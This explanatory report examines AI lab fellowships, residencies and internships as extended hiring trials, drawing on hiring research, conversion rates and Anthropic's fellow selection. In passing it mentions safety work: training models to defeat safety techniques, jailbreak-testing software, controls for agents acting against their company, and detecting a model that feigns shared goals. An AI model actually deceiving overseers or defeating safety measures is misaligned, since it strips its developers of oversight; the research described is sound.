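# Paid fellowships and internships as extended work trials for AI lab hiring

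## What are these paid placements, and what makes one a work trial?

Some AI companies pay outsiders to do research with their staff temporarily. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) all run these placements, which mostly last three to six months, and call them fellowships, residencies, internships or student researcher roles. An extended work trial is a period of weeks or months in which someone does real, paid work and the employer can judge them before deciding whether to hire. A placement has served as one when a participant later takes a permanent job at the same company, because its researchers have by then watched them work for far longer than an interview lasts.

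### What safety teams do

A safety team is a group inside an AI company that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Google DeepMind's is called the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to Google DeepMind's job advertisement for the team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), its members look for the causes of misaligned behaviour in Gemini models and try to fix them. They also build controls on the company's own AI agents in case one acts against the company's interests, study the inside of models to find out what they are "thinking", and advise executives on risk.

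Research engineers and research scientists do this work, and their roles overlap considerably. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role on the team, "member of technical staff", which some people fill more as engineers and others more as scientists. Even the researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers.

Another advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, describes the daily work more concretely. An employee might train a language model to defeat one of the company's safety techniques, then measure how often it succeeds. Other tasks are building software that tests jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), writing questions that probe how models reason in dangerous situations, and contributing ideas, figures and text to papers. Most of this is experimental work, which involves devising a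 test, coding it, running it, interpreting a messy result and writing it up. A person can do much of this from outside the company, which is why a research placement can resemble the job.

### The kinds of placement

A fellowship is a funded research placement in which a researcher from the lab, called a mentor, supervises the fellow's project. The fellow is usually not the lab's employee. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months, aiming for a public result such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar Safety Fellowship in April 2026. Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, handles applications and workspace for both.

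The word "fellow" does not reliably identify a work trial, though. OpenAI used to run programmes called Scholars and Fellows that relied on a curriculum, and in 2022 it replaced them with a residency, which is a fixed-term, salaried job inside the lab for people moving into AI research. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) describes OpenAI's residency as a six-month paid programme for people from neighbouring fields such as physics or neuroscience. Jackie Hehir, who manages it, told applicants that residents are neither people seeking doctorates in machine learning nor employees of rival labs.

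Students can also take a research internship or a student researcher role. A research internship is a temporary job on a company's research team for someone still in a degree, often over a summer. Google aims its doctoral internship at students in their penultimate year and directs those at an earlier stage to its student researcher openings, according to Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027*. A student researcher holds a paid, fixed-term research role at Google while enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral programme. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* sets the role at 12 to 24 weeks, for at least four days a week, in person with a host team ("host" is Google's word for the mentor).

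Internships and student researcher roles look similar, but Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026) labels the doctoral role "non-conversion eligible" and describes it as intended for students who will not be seeking full-time employment afterwards. A non-conversion role is one that the employer says does not lead directly to a full-time job.

### Short work trials and probation

Recruiters normally use "work trial" to mean something much smaller. *Unpaid internships*, a note by the British law firm Irwin Mitchell, defines it as candidates performing some of the role's tasks during recruitment, so that the employer can see them in practice as well as interview them.

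METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, uses paid work trials in hiring. Applicants can expect some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial of "typically ~2 days", according to METR's *Careers*. METR pays for the tests and the trial and reimburses travel. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, asks for a 72-minute programming assessment, two interviews and then a paid trial of up to one week, according to FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*. METR's *Research Assistant*, an advertisement with a closing date in January 2024, describes a longer trial, usually a few weeks, as the last stage. That job was remote, however, and may not have been typical of METR's hiring at the time.

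In all these cases, the employer has a vacancy, the candidate has passed earlier stages, and both sides know that a hiring decision comes at the end. A fellowship or student role may have none of these features.

Employment law gives a rough idea of where a short trial ends and a job begins. In Australia, an unpaid trial may last only as long as a candidate needs to demonstrate the skills, which can be anywhere from an hour to one shift, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Unpaid trials*. An employer who wants to assess the candidate for longer can hire them as a casual employee or on probation, and must pay them for every hour.

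Probation comes after hiring. Acas' *What probation is*, guidance from Britain's workplace advisory service, describes it as a chance for the employer to assess an employee's performance, skills and fit, and for the employee to check that the job is right. It can be any length, and no law requires it. In practice, probation differs from a trial because an employee ordinarily stays at the end unless the employer decides otherwise, whereas a fellow leaves unless the lab makes an offer. OpenAI's residency falls between the two because residents are employees from the first day, but the programme has an end date.

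### Four features that decide how far a placement works as a trial

How well a placement can serve as a work trial depends on who employs the participant, whether the participant sees the lab's internal systems, how long the placement lasts, and whether the organiser says it can lead to a job.

| Placement | Employer | Internal systems | Length | Stated link to a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship | An outside partner, in the 2025 terms | Mainly open models and public interfaces | Four months | Possible, no guarantee |
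| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Fellows are external and receive a stipend | No access | Just under five months | None mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI residency | OpenAI | Works inside a team | Six months | "Pathway to a full-time role" at launch |
| Google student researcher (doctoral) | Google | Works with a host team | 12 to 24 weeks at Google DeepMind | Non-conversion |

Whether the lab employs someone affects who sees them work. Anthropic said when it launched its fellowship that fellows would not be officially employed by the company, and it later advertised the role with a "third-party talent partner" as the employer. A fellow's reputation inside the lab therefore probably depends on a mentor and a few collaborators. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Residency 2026*, residents join a research team as full-time employees, so more colleagues are likely to see them work, and to see them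 do work the team depends on.

How much of the real job a trial covers depends on access to internal systems. Farquhar and Shah argue that access to frontier models, information about how the company made them and large amounts of computing power allows safety research that would be hard to do outside a leading lab. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with external infrastructure, meaning openly available models and public interfaces, yet Anthropic says strong applicants for its safety team may have experience with "complex shared codebases". A mentor who watches a fellow work with public tools for four months can see how they design an experiment and write it up, but learns rather less about how they would cope with the company's own code.

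A four-month placement at 40 hours a week comes to nearly 700 hours, compared with about 16 for a two-day work trial at METR. The extra time lets a mentor see how a fellow responds when a project goes wrong, which is hard to arrange in a two-day exercise.

Organisers' statements about whether a placement can lead to a job range from encouragement to a plain no. In 2022, OpenAI called its residency a pathway to a full-time role, but in a more recent advertisement it wrote only that "some Residents may be considered" for one. Anthropic guarantees no offers, but it tells applicants that strong performance may indicate a good fit, and it looks for people who would be interested in a full-time role there. Such wording affects who applies and whether mentors have any reason to consider, week by week, if they would want the person on their team.

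A placement can have some features of a work trial and lack others. Google's student researchers are on the payroll, and those at Google DeepMind sit with the team for months, which gives the team a nearly ideal chance to observe them. Yet the doctoral role does not convert to a full-time job. Anthropic's fellows are outside the company and mostly use public tools, but more than 40% of those in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. One programme is limited evidence, but it suggests that a lab's willingness to hire from a placement can matter more than how closely the placement resembles the job.

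### Conversion, offer rate and joining rate

Conversion is the move from a time-limited placement to a full-time job at the same organisation. People often confuse two measures of it. The offer rate is the share of participants who were offered a full-time job, and the joining rate is the share who took one.

Suppose a lab takes on 20 fellows, offers jobs to 10 of them, and 7 accept. The offer rate is 50% (10 of 20), the acceptance rate is 70% (7 of 10), and the joining rate is 35% (7 of 20), which is the product of the other two. The offer rate shows what share of fellows the lab thought good enough to hire. The joining rate is the better guide to how many staff the programme supplied, but it understates the share the lab wanted to hire, because three fellows declined their offers.

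Employers outside AI already track these measures separately. NACE, the American association of colleges and employers, surveys companies about their interns each year, and its "conversion rate" is the joining rate here. *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years* reports a conversion rate of 63.1% and an acceptance rate of 88.3% for interns from 2024–25, which implies that roughly 71% received offers. The measures can also move in opposite directions. A year earlier, according to *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise*, employers made offers to 62% of their interns, down from two-thirds, while a larger share of the interns with offers accepted. These averages cover many kinds of employers, so they show how the measures relate but can't be used to predict the rates at an AI lab.

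Anthropic reported an offer rate of over 40% in its fellowship advertisement, and later announced that over 35% of past fellows had joined full-time. These figures are compatible, but they come from different dates and may cover different cohorts, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable acceptance rate.

### What else the placements are for

All three companies say these programmes have purposes besides choosing staff. Anthropic said its pilot, for 10 to 15 fellows, was meant to speed up safety research and widen the pool of people able to do it. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year and wanted to do more. OpenAI describes its Safety Fellowship as support for independent research and for "the next generation of talent". Google's stated aim for student researchers is academic collaboration. OpenAI's residency comes closest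 to an explicit selection process, but the company still says it wants to "identify, mentor, and develop" people.

The stated research aim is credible. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and the method became a key component of the safeguards on models at Anthropic's third safety level. Work like this gives a company a return on the stipend whether or not the fellow stays.

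A placement that also aims to train people can count as a success even if the fellow goes on to work elsewhere. Google DeepMind's safety staff may also advise research projects outside the company. Farquhar and Shah call this an investment in the field, and note with approval that many of the team's alumni now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also takes credit for fellows who found safety jobs at other organisations. An employer interested only in a trial would count the same people as rejections or as losses to a competitor. The training aim also makes it hard for fellows to tell why they didn't get an offer. The mentor may have been unimpressed, or may have got the paper they wanted when the team had no vacancy.

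## Why would a lab watch someone work for months instead of relying on interviews?

A fellowship takes months of a researcher's time, compared with an hour or two for an interview. The fullest account of why safety teams spend the extra time comes from MATS, a mainly Berkeley-based research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. For *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical research. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders that MATS picked from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so a view in the report could have come from 3 interviewees or from 20. MATS also runs the kind of placement its interviewees valued, which is a reason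 to check its conclusions against other evidence.

### From scarce supervisors to direct collaboration

The argument starts from a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organisation may have no room for more. It then hires very selectively, looking for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once. A disappointing hire uses up scarce supervision, so hiring managers want the strongest evidence they can get. MATS concluded that "direct collaboration experience with a calibrated reference" counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A calibrated reference is a recommendation from someone whose standards the hiring team knows and can compare across candidates. A placement inside a lab provides both the collaboration and the reference, because the mentor has worked with the candidate and the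 mentor's colleagues know the mentor's standards.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, gave figures for the shortage in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year and that he believed one manager there had 18 direct reports. He put the range at OpenAI at 10 to 20 reports per manager. A manager with 18 reports who did nothing else in a 40-hour week could give each of them a little over two hours. Kidd framed the hiring question as whether a person is "good enough to warrant the extra management overhead".

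Two other surveys had similar findings. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers struggle most to find people who can own and lead work independently. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reports that employers want visible proof that an applicant can do the work, and it urges job hunters to publish projects, posts and tools. The three groups probably spoke to some of the same organisations, so their findings aren't three independent confirmations. The published work that 80,000 Hours recommends can supply proof without a trial, but it doesn't show an employer how long it took or how much help the applicant had.

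A trial uses up the staff time it is meant to save, which is awkward for the MATS argument. A fellow needs a mentor for months, and most of the fellows a mentor supervises may never join the team. The argument works only if a limited loss of time is better than an open-ended one. A fellowship ends on a fixed date and often produces a paper, whereas a weak permanent employee needs attention until someone dismisses them. The argument also works only if the organisation is free to hire. MATS found that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal headcount limits, which apply however strong the evidence about a candidate is.

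### Which qualities take weeks to see

People interviewed by MATS said the most elusive quality in a technical researcher is research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Interviewers try to test for it. According to Yong and Joseph's *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, a candidate may have to say which alignment problems are most neglected, or design on the spot an evaluation that would detect a model pretending to share its developers' goals. The interviewer watches how the candidate breaks the problem down and whether they give way only to good objections. An hour of this can show whether someone reasons well aloud, but not whether they would drop a failing experiment in week three or waste another month on it.

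How much this matters depends on the kind of researcher a lab wants. In an earlier MATS study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues used 31 interviews to distinguish "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, from "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment. They thought iterators were fairly easy to identify on paper. If two postdoctoral researchers have spent equal time in academia, the better iterator is the one with more papers or code of the same quality. If two people get the same score on a coding test, it is the one who finished sooner. The method most interviewees trusted for identifying connectors was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

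In that same study, safety teams at the big labs were keenest to hire experienced iterators, who need a trial least. This weakens the case for long trials, at least as things stood in 2024. By late 2025, demand was still strongest for iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. If they are right, labs will be hiring more for the qualities that interviews and tests are worst at detecting.

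### Screening and the right to walk away

Economists treat hiring as a problem of hidden information, because employers can't directly see how candidates differ in ability. Candidates can send signals, such as a degree or a carefully tailored application. A signal works when it is harder for weak candidates to send than for strong ones, so that only strong candidates find it worth sending. Employers can also screen candidates by setting a task that sorts them. A work trial is a very expensive screen for the employer, but it is hard to fake because passing it involves doing the job.

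A trial also lets the employer part with people who don't work out, which makes uncertain candidates more attractive, as Edward Lazear showed in *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998). Suppose two candidates would earn the same wage. One will certainly do work worth 10 a year, and the other is equally likely to do work worth 0 or 20. In the first year, both are worth 10 on average. After that, the employer keeps the uncertain candidate if their work turned out to be worth 20, and otherwise replaces them with somebody whose work is worth 10. From the second year on, the job first given to the uncertain candidate yields 15 on average, while the job given to the safe one still yields 10.

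Lazear's argument depends on two conditions. The first employer needs an advantage over rivals, either private information about the worker or a cost to the worker of moving elsewhere. Otherwise, rivals would see that the candidate was worth 20 and bid up the wage until the first employer gained nothing. The uncertainty must also be partly about how well the person suits that particular firm, because differences in general ability give the first employer no such advantage.

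Fellowships satisfy these conditions only in part. Anthropic's fellows aim to produce a public paper, which anyone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind can read. But the mentor also learns things that stay private, such as who had the main idea, how often the mentor had to step in, and how well the fellow gets on with the team. On Lazear's account, this private knowledge makes it worthwhile for a lab to take a risk on an unproven person. The risk also costs the lab less than the one he described, because the contract runs out and the lab doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

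Some evidence that employers behave this way comes from *Exploration for Human Capital* (Kuhnen and Oyer, 2016), which studied 1,482 students and 383 firms recruiting at one leading American business school between 2007 and 2009. Students there take a summer internship between the two years of their MBA. The paper modelled a worker's productivity as the sum of general ability, fit with the firm and fit with the industry. Firms could already judge ability from grades, so an internship was most useful for learning about fit, and the data allowed a test of fit with the industry. Firms were less certain about the fit of applicants switching industries than of those who had already worked in the firm's own narrow industry.

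Firms favored applicants with industry experience at both stages, but less strongly for internships. The odds of a full-time offer were 2.38 times as high for these applicants as for others, while the odds of an internship offer were only 1.66 times as high. Firms took more chances on interns, whom they could let go in September. They also used what they learned from the internships, since 63% of interns with industry experience later received a full-time offer, compared with only 40% of the others. Of the 1,676 full-time offers in the data, 34% came from an internship.

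Kuhnen and Oyer concede that experienced interns may simply have been more productive, in which case the gap in offers would not show firms discovering bad matches. They also note that even experienced interns had offer rates well short of 100%, which suggests that budgets or fit with the particular firm also mattered. Banks and consultancies hiring MBAs also differ from a safety team hiring researchers. The closest parallel is between the industry switchers and people changing fields, such as the physicists and neuroscientists whom OpenAI's residency takes on. A firm that had to decide from an application alone would be more likely to pass them over.

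### How well interviews predict performance

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how well cheaper methods work. Psychologists measure this with validity, the correlation between a method's scores and later job performance, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a review of earlier meta-analyses, is the standard recent source.

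Raw correlations understate validity for two reasons. First, studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. Sackett and colleagues take 0.60 as the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee and divide the raw correlation by the square root of 0.60, so a raw correlation of 0.31 for job-knowledge tests becomes 0.40. Second, employers tend to hire high scorers, so a study of employees covers only a narrow range of scores, which also weakens the correlation.

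Earlier researchers had corrected heavily for the narrow range of scores among people who were hired. Sackett and colleagues found that these researchers had often measured the narrowing in studies of job applicants and then applied the same correction to studies of existing staff. Employers had usually chosen those staff by some other method, so their scores had hardly narrowed. When Sackett and colleagues removed the corrections they could not justify, most estimated correlations between selection scores and job performance fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

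| Selection method | Estimate used since 1998 | Revised estimate (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Previous work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | None (too little information) |

The revised figures may be a little low, because the review made no correction where it lacked the data for a sound one. Even so, the best method on the list accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42 squared). Years of relevant experience, which take up much of a CV, account for almost none of it.

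The last row, job tryouts, matters most here because it is the closest thing on the list to an extended work trial, but it is also the least satisfactory. For decades textbooks could cite a respectable 0.44 for it. Sackett and colleagues traced that number to a 1972 technical report on hiring in the oil industry, found no description of how it was derived, and set it aside. Nothing else in their review measures a trial lasting months.

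If long trials predict job performance better than interviews do, the reason is more likely the amount of evidence they produce than their resemblance to the job. A mentor sees hundreds of hours of work instead of one sitting. Work samples, in which candidates perform some of the job's tasks under test conditions, resemble the job far more closely than interviews do but have scored lower as predictors of job performance, so a lab can't assume that a trial will predict well just because it resembles the job.

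Some AI safety interviews may also fall short of the 0.42 figure for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against the same criteria. Yong and Joseph warn applicants that AI safety interviews are not standardised the way software engineering interviews are, and that each team often has its own approach. A team could still be consistent with its own candidates, but where interviewers improvise, 0.19 may be more accurate.

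### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much a trial could add. Suppose that 300 people apply for 12 jobs and that their ability follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. A lab that keeps the top share p of applicants on a measure with validity r can expect the people it keeps to be above average by

gain = r × φ(z) ÷ p

where z is the cut-off score that leaves a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. Hiring 12 from 300 means keeping the top 4%, for which φ(z) ÷ p is 2.154. With a structured interview of validity 0.42, the hires average 0.42 × 2.154 = 0.90 standard deviations above the mean. Someone at that level is better than about 82% of the applicants.

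Now suppose that the lab uses the interview only to choose 30 people, the top 10%, for a trial. For them φ(z) ÷ p is 1.755, so they average 0.737. The lab then keeps the best 12 of the 30, or 40%, for which φ(z) ÷ p is 0.966. The r for this stage is lower than the trial's own validity, because the trial partly repeats what the interview has already shown. Writing rI for the validity of the interview and rT for that of the trial, and assuming that their errors are unrelated, the correlation between ability and the part of the trial score that the interview could not have predicted is

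r = rT(1 − rI²) ÷ √(1 − rI²rT²)

That new part of the score is independent of the interview score, so choosing people by interview doesn't narrow its spread, and the gains from the two stages add up.

| How the lab chooses its 12 hires | Gain from the interview | Gain from the next stage | Average ability of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 0.905 | None | 0.90 |
| Interview, then a trial of validity 0.7 | 0.737 | 0.583 | 1.32 |
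| Interview, then a trial of validity 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.407 | 1.14 |
| Interview, then a work sample of validity 0.33 | 0.737 | 0.265 | 1.00 |

Both trial validities are assumptions because no dependable measurement exists, but the supervisors' ratings suggest an upper limit. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, one supervisor's rating can correlate with true performance at no more than the square root of that, about 0.77. A trial judged by one mentor could therefore reach a validity of 0.7 only if performance in the trial matched performance in the job almost perfectly. For a fellow who works with public tools on a topic the mentor proposed, 0.5 seems the safer guess.

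Even a mediocre trial helps, because it gives the lab a second look at 30 promising people. In this example, the two-stage process beats the interview alone once the trial's validity passes about 0.21. Any second look has this benefit, however, and the last row shows how much of it a lab could get from a work sample that takes days. A long trial should therefore be judged by its advantage over that row, which is 0.14 standard deviations on the cautious assumption and 0.32 on the generous one, and which requires supervising 30 people for months. The trial looks better if the lab interviews badly. With an unstructured interview of validity 0.19, hiring on the interview alone gives an average of only 0.41, and adding the trial of validity 0.7 raises it to 0.99.

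### Four weeks or four months

People in the MATS study disagreed about how long trials should be. Some found that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would sacrifice the research output.

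The two groups seem to want to learn different things. Four weeks is probably enough to see whether someone can work with the team and find their way around its code. Independence shows only after the mentor steps back, which in a three-month project may not happen until near the end, if at all.

As a rough illustration, suppose that in the worked example four-week trials let the lab try out 120 people instead of 30. If the shorter trial has a validity of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the longer one, trying more people can't make up for the difference. Even if the lab tried all 300 applicants and weighted interview and trial optimally, its hires would average 1.28, just short of the 1.32 from the longer trial. If the shorter trial has a validity of 0.6, trying 120 people raises the average to about 1.4, which beats the longer trial. The dispute therefore depends on how much a mentor's judgement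 improves after the first month, which 23 interviews can't settle.

### How AI has weakened the alternatives

Written applications have most clearly become less useful for judging candidates. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some users a tool that writes a tailored cover letter in one click. Before the launch, workers who tailored their letters got more callbacks. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters the tool had written. Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake, and the correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

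In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues saw no change in the overall amount of hiring or in wages after the real tool arrived, though that doesn't rule out a change in who got the work. They also point out that a shift towards track records may favour established workers over newcomers. Freelance programming jobs are small and short compared with a post at an AI lab, but newcomers face the same difficulty at labs, and a paid placement is one of the few ways to build a track record that an employer will trust.

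Take-home tests face a related problem, which Anthropic has documented with its own test. Tristan Hume is a lead on the company's performance engineering team, which makes models run faster on their chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), he described a test he had written two years earlier, in which candidates speed up a program running on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people had completed it, and it had helped the company hire most of the team. Hume thought it predicted performance well, particularly for people with little on their CVs, and several of his best engineers had joined straight from an undergraduate degree.

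Candidates could use AI on the test, which worked until the AI became better than the candidates. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where that model began to struggle, started the new version there and cut the time limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on the new version. He tried a harder problem from his own work, and the model solved that too once he gave it longer to think.

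The test that finally held up against the model was a set of odd puzzles in a tiny, heavily restricted programming language, unlike anything the model had probably seen in training. It was less realistic than the original test, which had worked because it resembled the job, but Hume wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work, so take-home tests could still work as of January 2026, though he openly wondered how long this one would last.

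Hume also listed what his engineers still did better than the models: difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. He found these skills hard to test objectively "without a lot of time or common context", both of which a placement of several months provides. His team builds infrastructure and doesn't do safety research, but MATS heard something similar from across the safety field. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. A mentor who works with a fellow for months is likely to see those consequences, which take far longer to appear than a two-hour test lasts.

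Interviews and work tests can partly reproduce the job. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some companies now allow AI in their coding interviews because employees use it all day. Applicants who want the researcher Neel Nanda as their MATS mentor spend about ten hours on a small research project, with AI if they like, and then present what they found. The project is closer to the job than any interview, and it takes far less of the mentor's time than a fellowship.

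### What can mislead a mentor

Months of observation can still produce a wrong verdict, partly because of luck with the project. To minimize the role of luck, Hume designed his test to avoid problems that hinge on a single insight and gave candidates many chances to show what they could do. He thought the puzzle version might be even more reliable because it has more independent parts. In a research fellowship, by contrast, the fellow tends to pursue one question for months. Sometimes the effect they are looking for doesn't exist, and a careful researcher ends up with a duller result than a careless one working on something else. Since the paper depends partly on luck, the many decisions the fellow made along the way are better evidence for a mentor to judge by.

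Favouritism is harder to guard against. After months of working together, a mentor may like a fellow, want their mentoring to have been worthwhile, or rate the fellow highly for sharing their taste in research. Hiring managers already discount academic references for similar reasons, and one told MATS that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Organisations suggested that each mentor write a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that a team could compare fellows who had worked for different people. A second rater would also help. If one rater's judgement can correlate with true performance at no more than 0.77, the average of two independent raters can reach about 0.87. However, the second rater must be a researcher who has seen the fellow's work first-hand, and a team whose manager has 18 reports may not have one.

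The hardest part of judging a fellow's work may be separating it from the mentor's contribution. At Anthropic, mentors pitch the project ideas, so a fellow's paper can rest on a question that the mentor chose and on weekly advice about what to try next. The same fellow might struggle as an employee who has to find the question alone, and hiring managers say they lack people who can work independently. A mentor can find out only by holding back, which puts the paper at risk, or by staying long enough to watch the fellow choose a second project. MATS fellows often stay long enough for that. According to Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution, about 75% of them continue after the first three months, usually for another six.

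## What does Anthropic learn about its fellows, and how?

Anthropic fellows normally have four months, compared with nine for many MATS fellows, so what the company knows about them at the start and can learn in that time matters a great deal. It has the results of a few hours of tests when they arrive, and several hundred hours of their research by the end.

### About eight hours of tests

Anthropic described the selection process in its August 2025 advertisement for British applicants. Applicants first named references who could say what it was like to work with them. They then took a 90-minute automated coding test in Python and a 55-minute live coding interview without any machine learning. In the final stage, they had a 15-minute research discussion with a team lead from Alignment Science and completed a five-hour take-home project with a 30-minute review. The tests, interviews and project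 took a little over eight hours in total, and an interviewer had to be present for only 100 minutes of that time.

References can tell Anthropic how someone behaved over months or years, which none of the tests can. The company collected written comments from them during the coding test and called them during the final interviews. However, it often won't know how demanding an applicant's former manager is, so these are rarely the calibrated references that hiring managers told MATS they wanted. References may also matter less than they did, since Anthropic told economics and policy applicants for the January 2027 cohort only that it might ask for them later in the process.

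The coding stages show whether an applicant can write working code quickly and adapt it when the requirements change. Anthropic called its automated test "unusually good" and thought it was as informative as an interview for some teams. A rejected applicant who blogs as Fail. Learn. Repeat. described the process in *I failed my Anthropic interview* (2025). The test had four levels, and each unlocked when the code passed every check on the previous one. The blogger finished with two minutes to spare, but needed only about 35 minutes when taking the test again that September. Practice may explain some of the difference, though the blogger suspected the first attempt had fallen on a bad day. Either way, one sitting was a poor measure of how fast this person could code.

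The blogger's application ended with the research discussion. The interviewer asked two open-ended questions that called for ideas about how language models behave, and the blogger sat in silence for about three minutes on the first. The blogger came up with plenty of ideas later, on a walk. About an hour after the call, the blogger's references received a message that Anthropic no longer needed to speak to them. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for the rejection. But a fellow has days between meetings to think about a problem, so a 15-minute brainstorm could exclude people who would have done well in the fellowship.

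The take-home project is much closer to the fellowship. After being rejected, the blogger accidentally received a notebook of code, access to an Anthropic model through its public interface, and instructions to investigate the model from the outside and present the findings. Anthropic can see from the project whether someone can choose a sensible experiment and explain the result, but it covers only an afternoon's work.

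Anthropic now says it puts little weight on credentials. In 2024, it listed education at a top institution and competition awards among the signs of technical excellence. By autumn 2026, it was telling applicants that it cared much more about their ability to do research, and that they didn't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic can learn the most from a trial when applicants have little of this on their record.

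### Who selects, employs and supervises a fellow

Constellation manages the applications and interviews, according to Anthropic's January 2026 advertisement, and runs the Berkeley workspace that many fellows use. Under the 2025 terms, another outside company, known as an "employer of record", legally employed the fellows on Anthropic's behalf and handled their pay and benefits. An Anthropic researcher supervises the work, and fellows who work remotely or in the shared workspace have few chances to impress anyone else at the company.

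Some mentors are also well placed to hire because they lead teams. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that Ethan Perez leads its Alignment Science team, Sara Price its Alignment Training team and Evan Hubinger its Alignment Stress-Testing team. All three were on the list of potential mentors in August 2025. A fellow who works for one of them is working for a possible future manager, who doesn't need a reference, while other fellows depend on their mentor to persuade a colleague.

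In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a programme lead to collect project proposals from its researchers, match fellows to projects and follow all the fellows' progress. The lead would also work with recruiters to place successful fellows in full-time jobs at Anthropic or other safety organisations. The lead can compare fellows across mentors, which should help correct for a mentor who praises everybody, but the lead sees much less of each fellow's work than the mentor does.

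### Choosing a project

In the autumn 2025 cohort, fellows spent their first week discussing projects that potential mentors had pitched. From these discussions, a mentor can learn which questions interest a fellow, whether the fellow notices the weak point in a proposal, and how they would narrow the project to fit the time available.

Because the ideas come from the mentors, Anthropic learns little from these discussions about whether a fellow could find a good question alone, and this gap may be growing more serious. When it opened a residency for established technical leaders in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that, as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on the ability to set an agenda and "judge what is worth doing". It was recruiting professors, company founders and very senior engineers because they often already have that ability. However, the residents will also work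 on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, so neither programme tests the ability directly.

### What a mentor can see in four months

When it launched the fellowship, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack. A four-month fellowship has time for about 17 of these meetings. At each one, the mentor can see what the fellow tried, how long it took, how they interpreted the result and what they want to do next. A mentor who criticises an experiment in one meeting finds out in the next whether the fellow fixed it, had a good reason not to, or ignored the criticism.

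A project on "subliminal learning", by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, shows how much can depend on the choice of experiments. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. The effect survived rigorous filtering of the data, which counts against the explanation that the numbers contain hidden references to owls. It also occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model, which is a strong clue to its cause. Readers of the paper can see that the team ran these checks, but a mentor also knows who suggested them and whether that person needed prompting.

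Mentors also see decisions that leave little trace in a publication. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports on work from May 2025, under the mentor Jack Lindsey, that looked inside openly available models for signs of a misaligned character. The researchers were initially excited about the direction but dropped it when they learned that OpenAI had done something similar. Someone reading a CV would find a short write-up of early results, while Lindsey could judge how quickly the researchers recognised the overlap, how they took the disappointment and whether their next idea was any good.

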